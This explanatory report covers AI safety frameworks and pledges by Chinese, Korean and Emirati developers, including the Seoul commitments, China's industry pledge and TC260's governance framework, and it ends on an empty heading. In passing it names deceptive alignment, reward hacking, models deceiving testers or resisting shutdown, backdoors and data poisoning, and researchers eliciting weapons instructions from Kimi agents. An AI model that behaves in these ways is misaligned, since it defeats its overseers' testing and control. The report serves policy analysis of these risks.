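# Safety commitments and frameworks of Chinese and other non-Western AI developers

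## What a safety framework is and which developers are involved

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, which test results it would consider too dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. METR, an American non-profit that tests such models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Ten are North American or British. The others are Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

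Developers outside the West have also made safety promises in other forms. Five of them signed an international pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and two more joined in February 2025. In China, 17 companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024. Every Chinese developer with a public service also works under state standards and binding rules.

"Non-Western" is a loose label for these developers. It covers companies from treaty allies of the United States (South Korea, Japan), from its rivals (China, Russia), and from states with ties to both, such as India and the United Arab Emirates. A Korean company and a Chinese one may have little in common beyond being based outside North America and Europe, and their governments want different things from them.

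### The parts of a framework

METR divides the published frameworks into nine elements, which together form a chain of if-then promises. A developer first picks risk areas, the ways its models could contribute to severe harm, and describes a plausible route from a model's abilities to that harm, called a threat model. Most frameworks cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some add large-scale persuasion, a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn money for its upkeep, or deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as its developer wants when monitored but otherwise pursues different goals.

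The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help with the harm in question. Some are sets of exam questions. Others are uplift trials, in which experimenters measure how much access to the model helps novices with a task. A tester who makes little effort will underestimate what a determined attacker could get the same model to do, so in seven of the twelve frameworks the developer promises to draw out the model's full abilities. Nine frameworks specify when the tests take place, typically during training, before release and after release.

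When test results show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. G42's threshold for biology, for example, is reached when a model could enable someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon. Some safeguards protect the weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Others govern use of the model through refusal training, filters, access limits, and monitoring.

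If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops. Nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The difference matters because an unreleased model can still leak or do damage inside the company training it. The remaining elements concern governance: who inside the company answers for the decision, which outsiders check it, and how the company revises the document. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework only if the company publishes it.

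METR found all nine elements in six of the twelve frameworks, including G42's. Naver's has five and lacks capability thresholds, protection of model weights, a commitment to elicit models' full capabilities, and conditions for halting development. METR recorded only whether each element appears, not whether it is binding.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of these documents trace back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents at Georgetown University, reproduces the text, which has eight numbered clauses.

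Under clause I, signatories commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and results from outside testers and the company's home government.

Clause II requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company must check whether a model has crossed them and how close it is to doing so, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government, and keep the thresholds in line with international agreements that its home government has joined. A note allows the company to define thresholds by capability,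 estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

Clause III covers how the company will find and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. Under Clause IV, the strongest, a company whose model meets a risk threshold may continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. Otherwise, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

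The last four clauses support the others. Clause V commits signatories to keep investing in their methods, and clause VI commits them to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to follow the first five. Clause VII requires public reporting, except of details that would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies should still share those details with trusted actors. Clause VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check their risks and conduct. The signatories also affirmed current good practices, such as internal and external adversarial testing, rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and labels that let users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

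Clause IV depends on the thresholds that each company sets for itself under clause II. A company that sets them very high, or words them vaguely, may never have to stop. The text creates no inspector or penalty and relies instead on each company's home government, which is China's for Zhipu and the United Arab Emirates' for G42. In the statements that accompany the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would have to follow. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, also welcomed it and asked for thresholds that are interoperable between companies and countries, which the eight clauses don't require.

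The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days before the summit, the British government added names to its page for the commitments. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to 20, seven of them from outside the West. The last column below is based on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of November 2025.

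| Signatory | Country | Joined | Framework for severe risks by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China | May 2024 | None |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | A framework for on-device AI only |

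Nine months after the deadline, no Chinese signatory had published the framework it had promised. France's Mistral and the American company Inflection had not published theirs either, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, did not sign the commitments, and no company from Japan, India or Russia did either.

### Pledges, standards and law

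Safety documents with similar wording can differ in how strongly they bind companies. The Seoul commitments are a voluntary pledge, and a company that breaks one risks embarrassment. A standard is a technical document, usually written by a committee, that companies may choose to follow until a regulator, customer or court starts to expect it. The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, is in this category. Laws bind companies whether or not they agree, and China's Cyberspace Administration supervises public AI services under legally binding rules.

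These categories overlap, in the West too. METR discusses company frameworks alongside the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must define measurable risk tiers, and California's Senate Bill 53, under which a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" a published framework. In California, a voluntary promise became a legal duty within about two years. In China the order was largely reversed, with state rules on content in force before companies made any pledges about catastrophic risk.

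### The developers and their models

China has by far the largest group. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, is the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. MiniMax makes multimodal models and character chatbots, and the investor Kai-fu Lee founded 01.AI. The non-signatories include DeepSeek; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; and ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot app leads its rivals in earning money.

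The two Emirati developers are G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi whose chief executive said at the Seoul summit that it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. In South Korea, Naver and Samsung have made the Seoul pledge. Japan, India and Russia also have companies that train large models, including Sber and Yandex in Russia, but none of them has made the pledge.

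Many of the Chinese developers, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The alternative is a closed model, which customers reach only through an interface that the developer controls. Alibaba does both, and keeps some of its larger Qwen models closed. The choice bears directly on safety promises. As UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains, a developer that has released the weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its trained refusals. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

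The urgency of these commitments depends on how capable the models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A separate Epoch AI (2026) comparison found that open models, regardless of country, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

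CAISI uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI fits this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to get one capability score per model, which it can compare with the scores of earlier American models. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is about eight months older. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that comparison, scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, this means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

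According to CAISI, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4 look about as capable as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not, and easy tests can hide a leading model's advantage because weaker models also score near the maximum.

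The same effect explains some of the headlines about parity, because when scores bunch near the top, a gap of a few per cent can represent half a year of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's annual AI Index. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, using a single leaderboard on which only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

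Several of the best-documented measurements cover cyber tasks only. UK AISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with closed models that were four to seven months older, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025, and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest the warning is sensible, since the model's cyber skills matched an American model from four months earlier but its overall capability matched one from six months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, though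 the network had no active defenders.

The gap may have widened since. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It suggested that the lag could reach nine months as Washington tightens access to chips and American companies make distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several Chinese labs deny the practice. The nine-month figure is a projection, and one of the indices behind the Tom's Hardware article had just changed its method.

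CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models trail the frontier by eight months. Epoch estimates seven months, UK AISI four to seven, and DeepSeek itself three to six. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the AI race, but the estimates are close enough to support a lag of roughly half a year. None of them covers Korean or Emirati models, though Epoch found that no country except the United States has held the frontier.

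A lag of that size makes it unclear whether the Seoul commitments apply. The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company half a year behind could argue that its models fall outside the definition. That argument is weak on substance, because a threshold such as G42's for biology describes something a model can help a person do, which is no less dangerous if an American model could do it first. A developer six months behind the leader reaches the same threshold about six months later, and if it publishes its model's weights, it can't recall them.

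## What Chinese companies have promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge called the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. At the time, Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed the commitments from the Seoul summit seven months earlier. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, rated the pledge the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

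The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses. Signatories promise to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and carry out safety research. They do not promise to set thresholds for severe risk, to stop if a model crosses one, or to publish a framework.

### Who wrote the pledge and who signed it

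The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is a consortium of companies under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the same ministry, does much of the alliance's work. CAICT announced the pledge and collects the signatories' reports on how they are carrying it out.

Signing was voluntary and the text contains no penalties, but the ministry's involvement gives it some force. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) traces China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to recommendations and an industry "self-discipline" pledge that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up in 2019 and 2020. A company that signed in 2024 therefore had reason to expect that some of the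 wording might become regulation. One precedent is weak evidence, though, and the earlier documents covered products that regulators already wanted to control.

The signatories fall roughly into three groups. Eight are large internet, telecoms and hardware companies or their subsidiaries: Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance. Four are start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other five are older AI and security companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360.

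Moonshot is not on the list. ByteDance is represented only by Volcano Engine, a company in its group, and did not sign itself. Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's models, is in a different part of the group, and it is unclear from the text whether the promise covers it.

### The six clauses beside the Seoul text

The table below pairs each clause of the Chinese pledge with the Seoul clause or clauses closest to it in subject. The last column lists what Seoul signatories promise on that subject but signatories of the Chinese pledge do not.

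| Chinese clause | Nearest Seoul clause | Promised only at Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams and risk management | I, II, III, IV and VI | Thresholds for intolerable risk; a halt if safeguards can't keep risk below them |
| II. Model testing | I | Assessment before and during training, "as appropriate"; use of outside testers' results |
| III. Data protection | None | Nothing |
| IV. Infrastructure security | III, in part | Security for unreleased model weights |
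| V. Transparency | VII and VIII | Public reporting on thresholds and safeguards; an account of any outside checks |
| VI. Safety research | V, in part | Continued investment in the company's own methods for assessing and managing risk |

Clause I is the closest match. A signatory must appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, form specialised teams to assess risk, and manage risk from development through deployment. The requirement for a named leader is more concrete than anything in Seoul's clause VI, which covers only roles, responsibilities and resources.

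The closest thing to a risk threshold in the Chinese pledge is the "realistic safety risk baselines" that signatories are to define "proactively". Seoul signatories must set thresholds at which they would find risks intolerable, explain how they chose them, and check how close each model comes to them. Signatories of the Chinese pledge only have to define baselines. They needn't publish them or measure models against them, and the pledge sets no consequence for a model that fails to meet them. The Chinese word translated as "realistic" means something closer to "in line with actual needs", which makes the standard looser still because each company judges its own needs.

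Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer has no safeguard that reliably prevents it. If the developer has signed the Seoul commitments and set a threshold for biological weapons, it has promised not to release the model. Under the Chinese commitments, it meets the testing pledge by running the test and the transparency pledge by mentioning the risk in the model's documentation. It could then publish the weights if it took "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which the text doesn't define, though Chinese law might still block the release.

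The Seoul commitments have no equivalent of that phrase about open source, as Singer notes, even though Chinese developers are strongest in open-source releases. The Chinese pledge applies to a signatory's AI models in general, so it also avoids the loophole in Seoul's definition of frontier AI.

Under clause II, red-teaming experts, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are to test it before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in "critical domains such as industry, education, healthcare, finance, and law". These tests mainly check whether customers can trust the model to do its job, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model performs harmful tasks. A more capable model will tend to look better on the first kind of test and worse on the second. The pledge does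 not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or AI-assisted cyberattacks. Companies are free to test for these risks in their red-teaming, and some may do so, but they can satisfy the clause without it.

The Chinese commitments are more detailed than Seoul's on data and infrastructure. Signatories promise to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training set, and to encrypt users' data and restrict access to it. They also promise regular penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into the company's systems, and an incident response plan that assigns responsibility and leads to improvements. These are all standard information security practices. The commitments do not explicitly mention model weights, the asset whose theft matters most for catastrophic misuse, but a company that did everything in clauses III and IV would probably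 also protect its weights better.

On transparency, signatories promise to describe a model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses, and to inform the public of potential risks through documentation or service agreements. They also promise to "proactively disclose safety and security governance measures". This clause could be read generously as a duty to publish something like a frontier safety framework, though it does not specify what a company must disclose, in how much detail or by when. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, had a deadline of the Paris summit in February 2025. The clause also does not require a company to say whether outsiders have checked its work.

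Clause VI comes closest to addressing loss of control. In it, signatories promise to research risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), and to share their findings. The clause does not cover decisions about whether to release a model.

Singer finds the two pledges strongly similar, with some identical wording, and concludes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary on China's safety institutions, likewise describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring Seoul's. This description is fair for the clauses on testing, organisation and openness but misleading for the pledge as a whole, because the thresholds and the conditional halt make the Seoul text more than a list of good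 practices. Concordia AI's editors more accurately wrote that the two overlap on transparency and research but that Seoul puts more weight on critical thresholds.

Singer suggests, plausibly, that the thresholds are missing because red lines could look too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and wanted to reassure companies after its pandemic-era crackdown on the technology sector. But three of the 17 signatories also accepted Seoul's red lines, two of them six weeks after the domestic pledge, so Chinese companies were evidently free to make that kind of promise.

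### How signatories are meant to show compliance

The preamble places signatories under "the oversight of all stakeholders" without naming anyone who will check. In practice, CAICT took on this role and asked the companies to report on implementation by 15 March 2025. According to Concordia AI, it wanted to know how their safety teams were organised and which datasets they used for safety evaluation, so that it could compile best practices for the industry. CAICT also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and pointed them towards OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which centre on thresholds and are stricter than the pledge.

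The results came out in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. CAICT and AIIA opened a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices under the six commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the summaries as fairly generic, with little insight into what any individual company does. A reader can learn that signatories run red-team tests, but not what DeepSeek tested for before a given release or what it found. The site is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than a published framework or a safety report on a specific model.

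At the conference, CAICT also presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed at the conference that the association had government support. But AI Frontiers reported later that year that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, so it is unlikely to be able to check whether companies keep their commitments.

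The revision kept the first five commitments, changed the sixth and added a seventh. In the sixth, signatories now promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI systems in high-risk scenarios, which brings the pledge closer to the concerns behind the Seoul text. But the revision also removed the references to agents and embodied AI, along with the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the pledge's only hint at loss of control. The seventh commits signatories to international dialogue on AI safety and to sharing their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

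The new text does not define "high-risk scenarios". But at the session where CAICT released it, the academy's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters evidently had such risks in mind but either chose to leave them out or could not get agreement to include them.

By then the website listed 22 signatories. The five additions were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is among the developers of China's strongest models, and Moonshot was still absent. AI Frontiers said that DeepSeek was conspicuously missing from the "second round" of commitments. This criticism looks overstated, because Concordia AI describes the 2025 document as an update of the 2024 one and the five newcomers as joining the original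 17, which include DeepSeek. The original signatories may never have been asked to sign again. In that case, DeepSeek's missing signature on the revised text would be weak evidence about its intentions, but the original signatories would also not have individually accepted the new promise on misuse.

In January 2026, a year after the companies signed the pledge, CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a research report on AI safety governance. CAICT wrote in the preface that industry urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action. This fits the view that the commitments state aims without saying how to reach them.

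A month later CAICT updated its benchmark for testing models. The first version, from 2024, covered content safety, resistance to attack and safety in applications. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the second version added a category for frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. Frontier safety frameworks address similar risks, and CAICT, which is state-backed, can now test for them whether or not a model's developer has promised to do so.

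Testing of this kind could hold companies to account better than their own reports do. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three signatories, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. But the pledge sets no consequence for a high-risk rating, so a company that receives one can remain a signatory in good standing.

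### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI under the Seoul commitments

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have promised more than this by signing the Seoul commitments. Each accepted the thresholds and the conditional halt, and agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit. Zhipu had almost nine months to write one, but MiniMax and 01.AI had only three days, so for them missing the date itself was hardly a serious failure.

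METR lists all three among the signatories without a framework. After the World AI Conference of July 2025, a commentary in AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance was uneven worldwide. The commentary is the more recent evidence for MiniMax and 01.AI.

Sources disagree about Zhipu's framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published a table titled *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*. It lists Zhipu's framework as published and its implementation as in progress, which contradicts both METR's list and the AI Frontiers commentary. The institute used companies' survey answers for some other entries, so Zhipu's entry may reflect what the company reported about itself.

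The Future of Life Institute has since reversed its position. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, states that Zhipu has no published framework and urges it to publish a full one. Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign, has therefore missed its deadline by at least 16 months. A panel of seven outside experts graded the company D- for safety frameworks and F for governance and accountability, and found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel.

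Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the index to answer the institute's survey, and the same panel considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. The reviewers credited it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing threats from models used inside the company. In September 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages, which suggests that it weighs risk when deciding how to publish a model. But it has no document that would let outsiders predict those decisions and object when the company departs from its own rules. The reviewers also found that Zhipu defers entirely to government guidance on extreme risks, which one of them called "complete passivity".

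The institute's grades deserve somewhat less weight because they rest mostly on public information, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It tried to offset a Western bias by briefing the reviewers on Chinese regulation, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Neither step changes the finding on the framework, which depends only on whether a company has published one.

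Zhipu's stock-market listing could in time make its promises harder to ignore. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion and has announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai, according to CAISI. Companies that sell shares to the public are legally liable for false statements in their prospectuses, whereas a company that breaks a summit pledge faces only criticism. A safety commitment repeated in a filing would therefore carry more weight than the same one signed at Seoul. The institute's reviewers still found a gap in governance when they looked at evidence collected up to five months after the listing.

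### What the companies outside Seoul say about their safety work

Large Chinese developers that never signed the Seoul commitments had the chance to do so. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the 2024 summit, and he cautions against reading their absence as a lack of interest. MLex notes that Alibaba and Tencent have both backed Zhipu and MiniMax, which gives them a financial stake in the outcome. Information about how Alibaba, Tencent and their rivals organise their safety work is patchy, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

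Alibaba's arrangements are the best described. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found two layers of safety work, one at the model level by the team that builds Qwen and a second by Alibaba's security team. They also judged Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that their developers did not intend. Mint, an Indian newspaper, summarises the company's stated principles as reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight. But Alibaba has no published framework, did not answer the institute's survey, and received almost the same overall grade as Zhipu. Its two teams satisfy clause I of the domestic pledge quite well, but outsiders can't tell which of them could stop a release.

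According to Mint, DeepSeek says it assesses safety and runs red-team tests throughout development, and includes safety data in training. For AI agents, it recommends limiting permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for important operations. This advice is sensible, but it is mostly for whoever deploys the agent, and it doesn't cover what DeepSeek itself would do if a model proved dangerous. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F overall and, unusually, listed no progress for it. DeepSeek may be doing more than it discloses. Part of an October 2026 Concordia AI briefing covers how the company limits reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require.

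Tencent has what Mint calls an AI safety framework, covering data, algorithms and operations. These categories concern the security of a company's systems and products, and are closer to clauses III and IV of the Chinese commitments than to anything METR would count as a frontier safety framework.

ByteDance has made the most visible organisational change. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (August 2026) describes a new top-level department that ranks alongside Seed and Douyin, the group's short-video business in China. Its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards, and evaluates quality for the company's models.

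Little of that is safety work in the sense of the Seoul commitments. Wang's background and the team's history suggest a focus on data quality and perhaps on the content that models produce, although a department of this rank could take on more. In mid-October, Concordia AI listed "Bytedance's new safety department" among the topics of its latest *AI Safety in China* briefing. This may be the same unit or a further reorganisation. If ByteDance has made one executive responsible for model safety across the group, it has gone further than the domestic pledge required, since only its cloud business signed it.

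Moonshot has signed neither pledge. Mint reports that the company began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. By the end of October 2026 it had also limited Kimi's use for offensive cyber operations, which Concordia AI covered in its 29 October briefing. Moonshot set these limits without having promised to, whereas Zhipu, which did make a promise, has not yet said which capabilities would make it stop.

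## Chinese state frameworks and standards that developers work from

The expert reviewers who graded Zhipu in 2026 found that it defers entirely to government guidance on extreme risks. The broadest such guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework from the standards committee TC260, which has published a new version every September since 2024. Version 3.0 covers models that deceive their testers, resist being shut down or break into real computer systems. The framework is advisory, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

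### How guidance reaches a company

TC260 writes the framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It drafted version 3.0 with state research bodies, institutes and companies, according to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A column in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, puts the number of organisations at 26. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), so some developers help write the advice they later receive.

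According to the OhmyNews column, national standards turn parts of the framework into technical requirements, sectors then write their own detailed rules, and companies use those rules to grade their products. Standards can also start in industry. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggests that industry bodies bring users and security companies together to write group standards, which could then become sector or national standards.

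Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB. Recommended national standards (GB/T), guidance documents (GB/Z), sector standards and group standards are optional. An optional standard can become compulsory if a regulation or contract refers to it. The framework is looser than any of these, because it mostly lists risks and suggests measures that may lead to standards.

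Some of those standards have followed quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. One of them, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, was in force by September 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risk. Sheehan and Singer infer from this that TC260 writes mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, though it also publishes the framework in English. But labelling suited a government that already policed online content, so its quick adoption is a poor guide to how fast advice on loss of control would become binding.

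The framework can affect companies before any standard exists. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that version 3.0 is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may use when overseeing companies. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* explains that a company whose AI agent leaks personal data may already face penalties under data protection rules, as well as claims for breach of contract. In such cases, a regulator or judge could use official guidance to decide what precautions a careful company would have taken.

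TC260's 2025 guide to emergency response for generative AI services can work in the same way. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* advises companies to use it as a reference for their own incident plans, which should cover data leaks, mistaken transactions, damage to live systems, and errors that spread from one agent to another. Such plans help a company contain harm after an incident, but they don't specify when to withhold a model.

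The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a binding article on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article itself places no specific duty on developers.

| Document | Date | Status | What brings a system within its scope |
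|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Any AI system, with measures matched to its risk grade |
| Emergency response guide for generative AI services | 2025 | Guidance | A safety incident at such a service |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy | Being an agent |
| Guideline on deploying and using agents | July 2026 | Guidance | Deploying or using an agent |
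| Agent-safety standard | In drafting, September 2026 | Mandatory once in force | Being an agent |
| Cybersecurity Law, article on AI | In force January 2026 | Law | Nothing, since it addresses the state |

### The principles and risks in Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with five principles. Regulators should be tolerant of innovation while holding a safety "bottom line", and should act promptly on risks to the public, national security, or human survival and development. They should match measures to the level of risk and adjust them as the technology changes. Technical safeguards should work alongside management rules, and model developers, service providers and users should have separate responsibilities. China should cooperate with other countries on rules and standards. The last principle is to prevent loss of control and keep AI "always" under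 human control.

Some of these principles have more weight than others. The same chapter calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and treats preventing safety risks as the starting point and goal of governance. It also endorses regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision with some room for error. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and version 3.0 has not reversed that order.

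TC260 sorts risks into three classes by source. Inherent risks arise from flaws in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI, or when an AI system does damage while operating. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

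The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why this list is so broad. Under inherent risks, TC260 includes export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software, a risk it attributes to "individual countries". According to the OhmyNews column, the framework also covers ideological security, cognitive warfare, cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions, along with the catastrophic risks that concern American lawmakers. A frontier safety framework in METR's sense covers only a few of these subjects. The longer list divides attention between severe risks and many ordinary ones.

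The chapter on inherent risks is the most relevant to developers. It covers invented answers, biased or poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, and instructions attackers plant in a model's input. It also names the theft of model weights, which the 2024 industry pledge doesn't explicitly mention. TC260 also warns that outsiders can't easily audit the safety mechanisms of closed models and that users may remove those of open models.

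### Models that deceive testers or take resources

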